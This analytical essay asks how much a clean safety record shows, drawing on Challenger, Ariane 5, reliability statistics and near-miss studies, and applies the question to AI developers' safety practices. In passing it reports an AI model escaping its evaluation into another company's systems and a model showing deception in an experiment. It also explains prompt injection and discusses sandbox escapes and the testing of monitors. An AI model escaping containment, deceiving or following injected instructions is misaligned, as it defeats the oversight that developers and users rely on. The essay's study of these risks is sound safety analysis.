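Thiokol also had evidence that did not depend on counting flights. In 1985 it had squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to mimic the joint opening. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The joint that failed on Challenger was at about 31°F.

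Leaving out the flights without O-ring damage was an error of reasoning that anyone working alone from the same chart could have made. The Rogers Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done the full analysis, so the engineers who were right about the cold had missed some of the best evidence for their own case. The handling of their warnings, however, was an organisational failure. In February 1985 an 18-page briefing that mentioned the effect of cold was cut to a single page for the top-level review, and that page left out temperature. Just before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking system wrongly listed the O-ring problem as closed, because Thiokol had proposed closing it while work on a solution continued. A Thiokol manager said he had proposed it "because I was asked to do it".

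Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the two officials responsible for the launch above Mulloy's part of the organisation, did not know about the teleconference. Mulloy and Aldrich spoke by telephone shortly after it ended, but they talked about the weather where ships would recover the boosters. Mulloy thought the O-ring question should be handled at his own level and that he and Thiokol had resolved it. The launch director later said that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

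People still disagree about how much the managers understood. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan argues that their organisation had taught them to see the hazard as acceptable. The written warnings from 1977 onwards support the Commission's view, while Lund's testimony supports Vaughan's. Lund was an engineer who had opposed the launch a few hours earlier, and he still didn't notice that he was answering the wrong question. Both views could be true, since people can sincerely believe something they have good reason to doubt. But if Vaughan is even partly right, replacing the managers would not have solved the problem.

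### Applying the argument to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening in AI development. They say four mechanisms are observable today: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. Their evidence is mostly weaker than this claim suggests.

Barkett and colleagues point to two sources of production pressure, both real: commercial competition and the rivalry between the United States and China. They then claim that the burden of proof has moved onto those arguing for caution, as it did at NASA. They cite four works in support, three of them from 2018 or earlier, including a mathematical model of a race to build AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Such theory can explain why a company would move the burden of proof, but it can't show that one did. They describe no release decision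 comparable to the Challenger teleconference, so this part of their argument relies on the analogy with NASA.

According to the claim about false assurance, developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety, so each release makes it harder to ask for stricter standards before the next. The most concrete example its proponents give is the July 2026 escape from OpenAI's evaluation into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The escape shows that the containment was inadequate, but not why OpenAI had trusted it. It would be a case of false assurance if OpenAI's staff had become complacent because earlier evaluations had gone well, but not if they had made an engineering mistake that they would have made without those successes.

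Several safety researchers have left AI companies and said publicly that the companies put products first. This is some first-hand evidence for structural secrecy, but it is mostly testimony about priorities. One of the researchers, Jan Leike, led OpenAI's alignment work and described himself as an executive there. Because he was so senior, his complaint that safety lost out to products sounds more like a disagreement among people who had the information than a warning that never reached senior management. That problem may be just as serious, but better reporting lines wouldn't fix it.

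The facts about oversight are the hardest to dispute. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed, which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing's role in certifying its own 737 MAX. It is strange to call this erosion, though, because AI companies never had much independent oversight to lose. Without a regulator, drift is harder to catch, but that does not show that any has occurred.

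Barkett and colleagues concede much of this. They write that "consistency is not proof", and that the departures and rewritten safety policies would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. They also accept that AI developers talk about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They reply that awareness isn't enough if the structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

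Their most useful proposal is that developers should move to each new stage of a release only with positive evidence of safety, and should give the power to halt to people who do not report to those responsible for shipping. If a developer instead moves ahead unless somebody finds a problem, anyone with doubts has to prove the danger, as Boisjoly had to. By the proposal's standard, OpenAI did fairly well when it paused its long-running model, although it decided for itself whether the new safeguards were good enough.

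In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes and endorses a narrower argument from a 2025 essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger is concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. A model's output is unreliable even without an attacker, but companies increasingly let it trigger consequential actions without human review. He thinks they relax because "it worked last time", and that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

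This fits Vaughan's concept better than most of what Barkett and colleagues describe, because there is an established norm to deviate from. Security engineers have long taught that a program should check untrusted input before acting on it. Outsiders can also see part of the deviation by examining what a product lets a model do. But Rehberger is inferring why companies deviate. A company might have decided that the product was worth the risk, which would be a calculated gamble rather than drift. In the passage Willison quotes, Rehberger describes vendors in general and doesn't trace how any one of them reached its decision.

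A clean record is also weaker evidence in security than it was at NASA. Every shuttle flight put the seals under load, and engineers could measure the damage afterwards. A product with a prompt injection weakness may show no sign of it until an attacker decides it is worth exploiting. Attackers have more reason to try as companies connect models to more valuable things. For example, an email assistant could go a year without an attack because it could not yet make payments.

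### Telling drift from sensible adaptation

Critics of this approach can object that after an accident, any adaptation looks like drift. Organisations change their practices all the time, and many rules deserve to be relaxed. When something goes wrong, investigators trace the changes that led to the accident and describe them as a slide towards disaster. Nobody holds an inquiry into the organisations that made similar changes and were fine. Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often these dynamics end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in each of five industries. But the review covered studies that had applied the idea of normalised deviance, so they are not a fair sample of what happens when organisations relax a rule.

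The objection is right that these cases do not show how often relaxing a rule leads to trouble. The rate could be one in three or one in 3,000. But the objection would defeat the argument entirely only if nobody could tell drift from adaptation before an accident.

Barkett and colleagues suggest using timing to tell whether a company is learning or drifting. Changes to its safety policy should follow new safety information if it is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is drifting. This pattern is worth checking over many revisions, but the timing of a single revision is weak evidence. A rival's release may itself provide safety information, and a company under pressure can wait for a convenient study before making a change it had already decided on.

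A more direct test is whether the organisation had evidence for the relaxed practice besides the absence of disaster. The evidence should exist before the change, cover the conditions in which people will use the new practice, and come from a test or observation that could have shown the practice to be unsafe. A laboratory test in which the seal might have leaked meets the last requirement. The shuttle's safe return adds little, because the shuttle might well have come back even if the seals were dangerous.

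At first, NASA does better on this test than Feynman's remark about Russian roulette implies. In 1984 it had a calculation of the worst erosion and a laboratory result showing that a ring could survive it. This was real evidence, though the margin was thin. The evidence was much weaker by the summer of 1985, because a ring had eroded by nearly twice the calculated maximum. NASA revised its argument for the nozzle joint, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that the failure should also have cast doubt on the calculation for the field joints. NASA had almost no evidence that a launch at 31°F would be safe. Mulloy cited two gas tests at 30°F in which a full-size ring had worked, but the engineers had done them in a test device instead of an actual joint, and Thiokol's own test at 50°F suggested otherwise.

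The same test applies to AI companies. OpenAI, for example, began adjusting its new monitor to interrupt people less often. It would have evidence for the change if it planted bad actions in some sessions and found that the adjusted monitor still caught them. If it only observed that nothing had gone wrong since the change, it would be relying on luck. The test is about what the organisation knew, so a practice can fail it and still turn out to be safe.

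An organisation that wants to pass a review can produce a long list of reasons. When Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in December 1985, it gave 17 reasons, including tests it had not yet done. A reviewer therefore has to read each reason and cross out any that are only plans or further appeals to its past record.

The test can also count against a precaution. Mulloy fairly pointed out that 53°F was only the temperature of the coldest flight so far, and that nobody had established it as the limit of safety. If neither the rule nor the exception has good evidence, the decision depends largely on what would be lost by waiting. On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol had first suggested waiting until noon or later the next day.

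## The case that a changed system needs new evidence

Supporters of the third view of past success treat a clean record as a set of observations of one system in one deployment context. From those observations, they can easily calculate an upper limit on how often the system is likely to fail in that context, but the limit applies only until the system or the context changes.

### What a clean record shows

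Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would give such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves

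(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after no failures in n independent trials, and it is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with an operation, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

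NASA had flown the shuttle successfully 24 times before Challenger's last launch. For that record, the rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/24, or 12.5%, and the exact equation gives 11.7%. The record was therefore compatible with losing one shuttle in every eight or nine flights, but also with a much lower failure rate. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be about 70%.

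If a developer has watched an agent complete 10,000 runs without incident, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000 runs. Over a million customer runs, the same bound allows 300 failures. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a failure means a badly worded email or a deleted database. To reduce the bound to 3 in a million, the developer would need a million clean runs.

The count of zero failures also has to be accurate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study cases such as a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car can go ahead with a planned manoeuvre. A crude log might record that the monitor made a mistake, but not whether it intervened for no reason or missed a real danger. They show that an assessor can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such a log even when trying to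 be conservative. A log that records only the outcomes of an AI agent's actions has a similar weakness, because it counts near misses as successes.

### Runs that are not independent

Ten thousand runs can provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent runs would. Suppose the developer ran each of 100 tasks 100 times. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the task, the repeats add very little, and n is closer to 100 than to 10,000. The bound is then about 3%, which allows 30,000 failures in a million runs instead of 300. *AgentS4D* (2026) is a benchmark of the risks of agents that work in a user's digital workspace. Because cases derived from the same task are not independent, it calculates its margins of error by resampling its 76 source tasks, each with all its cases.

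*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that when an assessor allows for dependence between tests, further tests without a failure can eventually reduce confidence that the system meets its target. A system that fails rarely and at random should fail a test sooner or later. If it never does, the assessor may start to suspect that the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions and so provide little evidence about harder ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this loss of confidence can't happen if the system might have no faults, since a faultless system would also pass every test. A simple shutdown mechanism in a nuclear reactor could plausibly have no faults, but this is much less plausible for a large language model.

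### Why the bound lapses when something changes

The rule's derivation uses the same p for every trial, including future ones. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, point out that p is certain to stay the same only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. For example, a car's record in summer is a poor basis for predicting its record in winter.

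Engineers in other fields can sometimes get round this by testing a product under more stress than it will meet in use. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will normally hold 50. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* why this rarely works for software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events instead of under a steadily rising load. They knew of no way to measure how much more stressful one environment was than another, so they could not use a program's reliability in one to predict its reliability in the other.

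Longer runs alone can weaken the bound. Suppose the 10,000 clean runs lasted ten minutes each, and customers now want the same agent to work for a week at a time. The developer has observed 100,000 minutes of work, which is only about ten weeks. Even if the chance of failure per minute stays constant, the bound on the chance of failure in a week-long run is about 26%. Assuming a constant rate is favourable, because an agent may do things on the third day that it never does in the first ten minutes. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, became worse at remembering instructions as its runs went on.

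If nothing connects the new failure rate to the old one, the developer has no relevant trials and the upper bound on the new rate is 100%, which does not imply that the new system is likely to fail. Any confidence in it has to come from something other than the old record, such as a new test or a good argument that the change could not matter.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The software ran on two identical units that measured the rocket's motion, one of them a backup.

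One of the unit's routines aligned it before launch. The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because earlier Ariane rockets had needed it in case of a late hold in the countdown. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The engineers had left this conversion unprotected because they believed the number had a large safety margin, and on Ariane 4's flight path it did. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast. The number became too large and the unit shut down, just after its backup had shut down for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error message from the unit as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

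The assumption about the number was true for Ariane 4 but became false when Ariane 5 flew a different path. Another hundred successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have made Ariane 5 any safer. Bishop and colleagues put the initial control system's probability of destroying the rocket at 100%.

The board found that nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's flight path before the launch. When engineers simulated it afterwards, they reproduced the failure. One such simulation before the launch would therefore have told them more about the unit's safety on Ariane 5 than its entire record on Ariane 4. The engineers had a good reason to leave working software alone, since any change could have introduced a new fault. But they could have kept the code and still tested it on the new flight path.

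### Counting old runs at a fraction

Most changes are less drastic, and it would be wasteful to discard the old record every time. A simple compromise is to count each old run as a fraction a of a new one, where a is between 0 and 1. The chance of a clean record becomes (1 − p)ᵃⁿ, and the same derivation gives an upper bound of 3/(an). For the agent with 10,000 clean runs, the choice of a makes a large difference:

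| Value of a | Old runs count as | Upper bound | Failures allowed in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 runs | 0.03% | 300 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 runs | 0.06% | 600 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 runs | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 runs | 3% | 30,000 |
| 0 | No runs | None | Any number |

If the developer adds m clean runs of the new system, the bound becomes 3/(an + m). When a is 0.01, 900 new runs reduce the bound from 3% to 0.3%. When a is 0.5, the same runs reduce it only from 0.06% to 0.05%. New tests are therefore most valuable to someone who doubts that the old record applies.

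The value of *a* is a judgement, because the old runs contain no information about the new system. One competent engineer might choose 0.5 and another 0.01, and their bounds would differ by a factor of 50. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that an assessor would need a convincing measure of how similar two products are, and that none existed.

A single fraction is also misleading when a change either does nothing or breaks something badly, as on Ariane 5. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a change is harmless but sees a 10% chance that the new version fails in one run out of ten. No number of old runs can reduce that 10%, but 30 clean runs of the new version would reduce it to about 0.5%, because a version that bad would get through 30 runs without failing only about 4% of the time. If the developer instead fears a version that fails once in 1,000 runs, 30 clean runs would leave the 10% almost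 unchanged, and a similar reduction would take about 3,000. Checking whether a change has badly broken something therefore takes few runs, and developers have little excuse for not doing it.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Some failures are so harmful that even a stable system would need an impractical amount of testing to show that they are rare enough. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure to show this, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at the required rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

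They reach a similar result with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. An assessor who starts with no useful belief and sees a program run for T hours without failing should give it a probability of T/(T + t) of running for another t hours without failing, and so an even chance of running for another T hours. An assessor who needs an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must practically believe the program is that reliable before testing starts.

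Ricky Butler and George Finelli made much the same case in another 1993 paper. According to Bishop and colleagues' summary of this work, developers could not convincingly show that complex software had no faults, and they could not feasibly test it enough to show that the remaining faults were sufficiently rare.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew about twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each matters less. Each fix also changes the system and can introduce a new fault. On some large systems, another fix eventually became as likely to make the software worse as to improve it. This seems especially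 relevant to AI, because retraining a model to remove one behaviour may alter others.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft manufacturers because they can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. Showing that an agent fails no more than once in 1,000 runs takes only 3,000 independent runs without a failure, and that rate is good enough for many uses. For other uses, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged the use of separate backup mechanisms. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences outside the model.

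### What past safe operation can add

Bishop and colleagues ask the more modest question of how likely a system is to get through a limited period of future operation without a mishap. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the probability that the system has no dangerous faults, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else. If the system does have faults, the worst case is a failure rate just low enough for it to have survived so far. A system with a very high failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a very low rate would probably survive the next period too.

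Suppose the assessor was initially 92% sure that the system had no dangerous faults. After any period without a mishap, the assessor can be 95% confident that there will be none in up to five times as much future operation. An assessor who was initially 50% sure can be that confident about only a fifth as much operation as in the past period. To be 95% confident about 100 times as much, the assessor must have been about 95% sure at the start, so the mishap-free record adds almost nothing.

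This horizon shrinks when use is growing. If a manufacturer adds cars to the road at a constant rate, the fleet will accumulate another five times its past operation in only about 1.45 times the length of the past record. Use of AI products can grow much faster. If use of an agent doubled every month, it would accumulate another five times its past operation in about two and a half months, even if the record went back several years.

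The method also relies heavily on the initial belief. By the standard calculation, a manufacturer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars kill no more people per mile than average American drivers. It would need only 69 million if it were already 90% sure that its cars were 100 times safer than those drivers. Such beliefs need evidence of their own, because even systems that were expensively checked can have serious faults. Bishop and colleagues mention that early space shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

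A manufacturer that updates its cars can still use the old safety record if it can show that the changes don't make the cars less safe. It can then count the old version's safe operation as the new version's, and any error will underestimate the new version's safety. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) study a related case in which engineers think the replacement is better. But a more capable AI model may be less safe, even if it does every task more reliably, because it may be better at finding weaknesses in its sandbox.

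Some statisticians object to this much pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", because cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further decisions. For example, if an old safeguard has 10,000 clean trials and a new one has 100, the upper bounds on their failure rates are 0.03% and 3%. The old safeguard looks 100 times better only because it has been used more. A developer who always chose the safeguard with the lower bound would fall into the competency trap. The bound is useful for deciding how much a system's own record justifies, but it is a bad way to rank systems with very different amounts of testing.

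### The argument that safety frameworks imply unreasonable confidence

AI developers seldom publish any of these numbers. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) examines versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI safety frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI smarter than people. At least OpenAI's framework has changed since the review, but most of the paper's argument is about what any framework of this kind leaves out.

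They begin with testing. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model may also have one that testers miss and users later draw out with better methods. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, but the frameworks tend to treat it as the model's actual level. For example, DeepMind describes safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", when it can only mean models it has assessed as posing such risks.

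The frameworks also concentrate on threats the company has thought of. Collman and colleagues compare this with crossing a minefield, where it isn't enough to avoid the mines you can detect. A company can make every listed threat unlikely and still face a large total risk from the unlisted ones. Because a model's abilities tend to improve together, a model that crosses a listed threshold may also have crossed unlisted ones.

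Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the total risk it is creating, how reliable its safeguards are, and how often its tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm. They also want it to state how much risk it is willing to accept and explain where its numbers come from. Without these numbers, they argue, a company cannot show that the benefits of continuing outweigh the risks. OpenAI, for example, promised to repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. They say this promise relies on a hidden assumption that nothing dangerous will appear after a 50% increase, and that nobody knows whether this is true.

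The case for new evidence is most convincing about missed dangers, partly because a developer could measure how often its testers miss some of them. It could train several models to have a dangerous ability and hide it, then see how often the testers find it. If they found it in all of 30 independent attempts, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 10% on the miss rate. This estimate would be better than none, though it would apply only to abilities hidden in a similar way.

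Collman and colleagues' comparison with mature industries is less convincing. They say that such industries, NASA for example, put numbers on their uncertainty. But Bishop and colleagues report that Western aviation regulators accept evidence that the manufacturer followed good practice, and do not require statistical evidence about design faults in software. An aviation standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote left out numerical targets because no available method could support them. A number that nobody can justify may give people too much confidence. Collman and colleagues answer that even a guess should be published, because others can then criticise it and the company can update it. This is a good answer for judgements such as the value of *a*, since a developer that relies on an old record is already making the guess. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in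 frontier AI safety cases*, also accept that a developer often can't claim outright that a system is safe, which makes it more important for the developer to state how confident it is.

Collman and colleagues also believe that building artificial superintelligence at the present level of understanding would likely cause extinction. They mostly assert this here rather than argue for it, but as they point out, their criticisms of the frameworks don't depend on it.

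They are most sceptical about learning from current systems, which they think does very little to help predict what much smarter ones will do. This amounts to setting *a* close to zero, but they don't apply the same scepticism to bad news. Since Claude 3 Opus had shown deceptive behaviour in an experiment, they say developers should assume that any more competent model may do the same. The asymmetry is partly justified, because a single failure shows that failure is possible and no number of successes can rule it out. But treating one model's failure as a warning about later models makes sense only if successive models have something in common.

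### What carries over between successive models, and how to measure it

Successive models do have a lot in common. A developer usually trains them with similar methods and much of the same data, and often runs them behind the same safeguards. OpenAI's case for continuity relies on these similarities, and it would be unreasonable to treat each new model as a complete unknown. Developers also replace their models so often that they could never gather much evidence if they started from zero each time.

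A method's past successes support only modest confidence in its next product. Littlewood and Strigini treat each product as an independent trial of the method. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n trials should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose last five models were all safe, this is 6/7, so there is a 14% chance that the next one is unsafe. It would take 98 safe models in a row to reduce that to 1%. The developer may know much more than its tally of successes, but any further confidence has to come from that knowledge, and Littlewood and Strigini found little quantitative evidence that most software methods worked as well as their supporters claimed. Models built with the same method can also share faults. If all five had the same gap in their training and nobody used them in a way that exposed it, the five successes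 may provide little more evidence than one would.

How much of the old evidence still applies also depends on the assumption. If a test showed that a sandbox blocks a particular attack, the result still holds when the developer puts a new model in the sandbox. The absence of escapes by earlier models is weaker evidence about the new one, since the earlier models may have stopped after a few attempts.

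When the model stays the same and only its use changes, the developer can estimate *a* from detailed records. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for machine-learning components in autonomous driving, estimates the probability of failure separately for each kind of situation. Suppose that an agent met an obstacle, such as a blocked website, in only 100 of its 10,000 clean runs. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3% for runs with an obstacle and 0.03% for the others. If the agent will meet obstacles in half of its new work, the combined bound is about 1.5%, or up to 15,000 failures in a million runs. As evidence about the new work, the old runs are therefore worth about a fiftieth of their number, or 200 runs.

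According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several upper bounds, as this calculation does, makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 95%. With the old mix of work, for instance, the same method would give 0.06% instead of 0.03%. More seriously, the old records can't provide a rate for situations the agent has never met, so those situations need new tests.

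When the model itself changes, the developer can run the old and new models on the same tasks and compare their failure rates in each situation. Disasters are too rare to compare this way, but the developer can count more common events, such as how often each model tries to get around a block and how long it keeps trying. It can then check how well each old model's rates predicted its successor's in earlier upgrades. Suppose the predictions were right to within a factor of two in nine upgrades out of ten, but wrong by a factor of 50 in the other. That one bad prediction matters most for safety, and an average would hide it. The developer should also write down its prediction before each new comparison. Otherwise, if the prediction turns out wrong, it will be tempted to decide that the two models were never alike.

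## What other safety-critical industries show about learning from success and failure

Aviation, spaceflight and medicine have much longer safety records than AI development. Their history can help show whether success leads organisations to keep old assumptions and whether failure leads them to revise them. The best-known evidence comes from accident investigations, which describe in detail how an organisation went wrong but cover only organisations that had a serious accident.

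### What accident investigations leave out

Suppose that 90% of the organisations that have a disaster had first drifted away from their own safety rules. To judge how strongly drift predicts disaster, we also need to know what share of the other organisations drift. If 1% of the organisations in an industry have a disaster and only 10% of the others drift, a drifting organisation has about an 8% chance of disaster, so drift is a serious warning. If 80% of the others drift, the chance is about 1.1%, barely above the 1% average. Accident investigations can show how common drift is among organisations that have disasters, but not how common it is among those that don't.

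For wider evidence, Barkett and colleagues rely on a review of several industries by Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for papers that used that term or "risk normalization", and narrowed 147 results to 33. These papers provide weaker evidence than their number suggests. Thirteen are conceptual articles, seven are case studies, and seven analyse accidents, incident reports or legal claims. Only four rely mainly on watching or interviewing people at work, and two are reviews. The evidence on nuclear power is a single conceptual article. Sedlar and colleagues didn't grade the quality of the papers, because the usual grading tools make no sense for conceptual work, and they call their own findings preliminary.

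The review therefore shows that researchers in many industries find the idea useful, but not that drift is common. A few of the papers describe ordinary work. Train drivers told researchers they were more likely to take shortcuts when running late, and their interpretation of signals had gradually shifted in ways that let trains move faster. Experienced pilots reported getting used to the risks of bad weather, and took more risks than less experienced pilots. These findings make it more believable that drift is an everyday process, though each comes from a few dozen people at most.

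### Experiments on near misses

An experimenter can avoid the selection problem by choosing the outcome. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped to prevent a failure. Participants gave much the same ratings to the manager who had a near miss as to the one who succeeded, but gave different ratings to the manager who failed.

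In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This matters because surviving a hazard can be a good reason to feel safer, so Dillon and Tinsley had to consider whether participants were simply learning from the evidence.

Harmless foam loss can justify a higher estimate of risk. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that foam will fall off a fuel tank on any flight, and she is as confident in this as if she had watched 100 flights. She has almost no idea whether falling foam would destroy the spacecraft, so she puts that chance at 50%. Her estimate of the risk per flight is then 0.5%. On the next flight, foam falls and does no harm. Under the standard rules for updating beliefs, she should raise her estimate of the chance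 that foam falls to about 2% and lower her estimate of the chance that falling foam destroys the spacecraft to about 33%. The estimated risk per flight rises to about 0.66%. If no foam had fallen, it would have dropped to just under 0.5%.

A near miss is therefore bad news when it involves something that wasn't supposed to happen, even if nobody was hurt. If the engineer already knew that foam fell on nearly every flight, another harmless fall would be mildly good news. But she should never treat a near miss and an uneventful flight as the same observation, as the participants roughly did when they rated the managers.

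Near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret them. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hazards such as a hurricane approaching a home and a storm threatening an oil rig. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose a tester sees a model's file transfer fail because a server was down. The tester could truthfully write that no data left the sandbox, but writing that data would have left if the server had been running is more likely to get the sandbox fixed.

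These experiments show how individuals judge a described situation, but in an organisation, reviewers may catch their mistakes. There is also some evidence from real operations. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems recorded during unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. People recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised the project's importance and put more weight on safety relative to other goals such as efficiency. The study was not limited to missions that ended in disaster, so it avoids the selection problem. However, the finding is only a correlation, and leaders may talk more about safety when there are more problems to find.

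### Whether organisations improve after failure

It is harder to establish whether organisations learn the right lesson from an obvious failure. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied the organisations that launched rockets into orbit worldwide between 1957 and 2004, using each one's past successes and failures to predict how its later launches would go. They concluded that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and retained what they learned from failures for longer. How much an organisation learned also depended on the size of the failure and on its earlier experience.

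*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on the method behind this and several similar studies. Even if launches failed purely at random, any failure would come last among launches with the same number of past failures, because it raises that number for every later launch. It would therefore come when the group's count of past successes is highest. A statistical model that includes both counts would seem to show that past successes make failure more likely and, to compensate, that past failures make it less likely. An analyst could easily mistake this pattern for learning.

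The paper tested the method on 1,000 sets of random data, each with 1,000 outcomes and a failure rate of 1%. No learning was possible, but the method produced statistically significant results far more often than the expected 5% of the time. This is partly because the running counts include every past outcome, so the usual tables for judging significance do not apply.

The paper then examined the 111,719 liver transplants recorded in the United States from 1989 to 2011. The old method, applied to data from 99 transplant centres, suggested that centres learned a great deal from patients who died within a day, but it suggested about twice as much learning when a computer assigned the deaths at random. A better method tests whether a death changes the risk for the centre's next patient. When the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 1.8%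 instead of 1.1%, though the estimate is imprecise. Deaths two to ten transplants earlier generally made no difference.

Organisations may still learn from failure. Transplants at a centre were about nine days apart on average, so ten of them cover only about three months. A rocket maker that loses a vehicle may stop flying for a year and redesign a part, and a test limited to the next few attempts could miss such slow improvements. The paper also says that its results do not refute the earlier studies, some of which adjusted the method in ways that might help. Madsen and Desai may well be right, but their result is less secure than it first appeared.

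*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, proposes that organisations shift their attention back and forth between safety and other goals. The researchers developed the idea from NASA's two shuttle accidents and tested it on the companies that introduced new drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error, such as one that led to the withdrawal of a drug for safety reasons. These companies then applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles linked to new clinical trials, but the change faded with time.

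This study also avoids the selection problem because its sample included the 98 companies that had no serious error. But its measures are indirect. A company that has just withdrawn a profitable drug may file fewer patents because it has less money, and may run more trials because the regulator insists. The study also measures attention rather than safety, and a company could reasonably go back to inventing drugs after finding and fixing the cause of its error.

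Polidoro partly disagrees with that last point. He says that a period without serious errors does not justify a weaker focus on safety. Among the reasons companies forget, he lists staff turnover, reorganisation, pressure from investors and new executives. None of these is evidence that the danger has gone, so he is right to distrust them. But an organisation that added precautions after every failure and never removed any would eventually have no time for other work. It needs a way to distinguish precautions that have become unnecessary from those that people are merely tired of.

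### Columbia and the limits of reform

NASA made a serious effort to learn from the loss of Challenger. It redesigned the booster joints and created a new safety office at its headquarters, then flew 87 successful missions. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven crew members.

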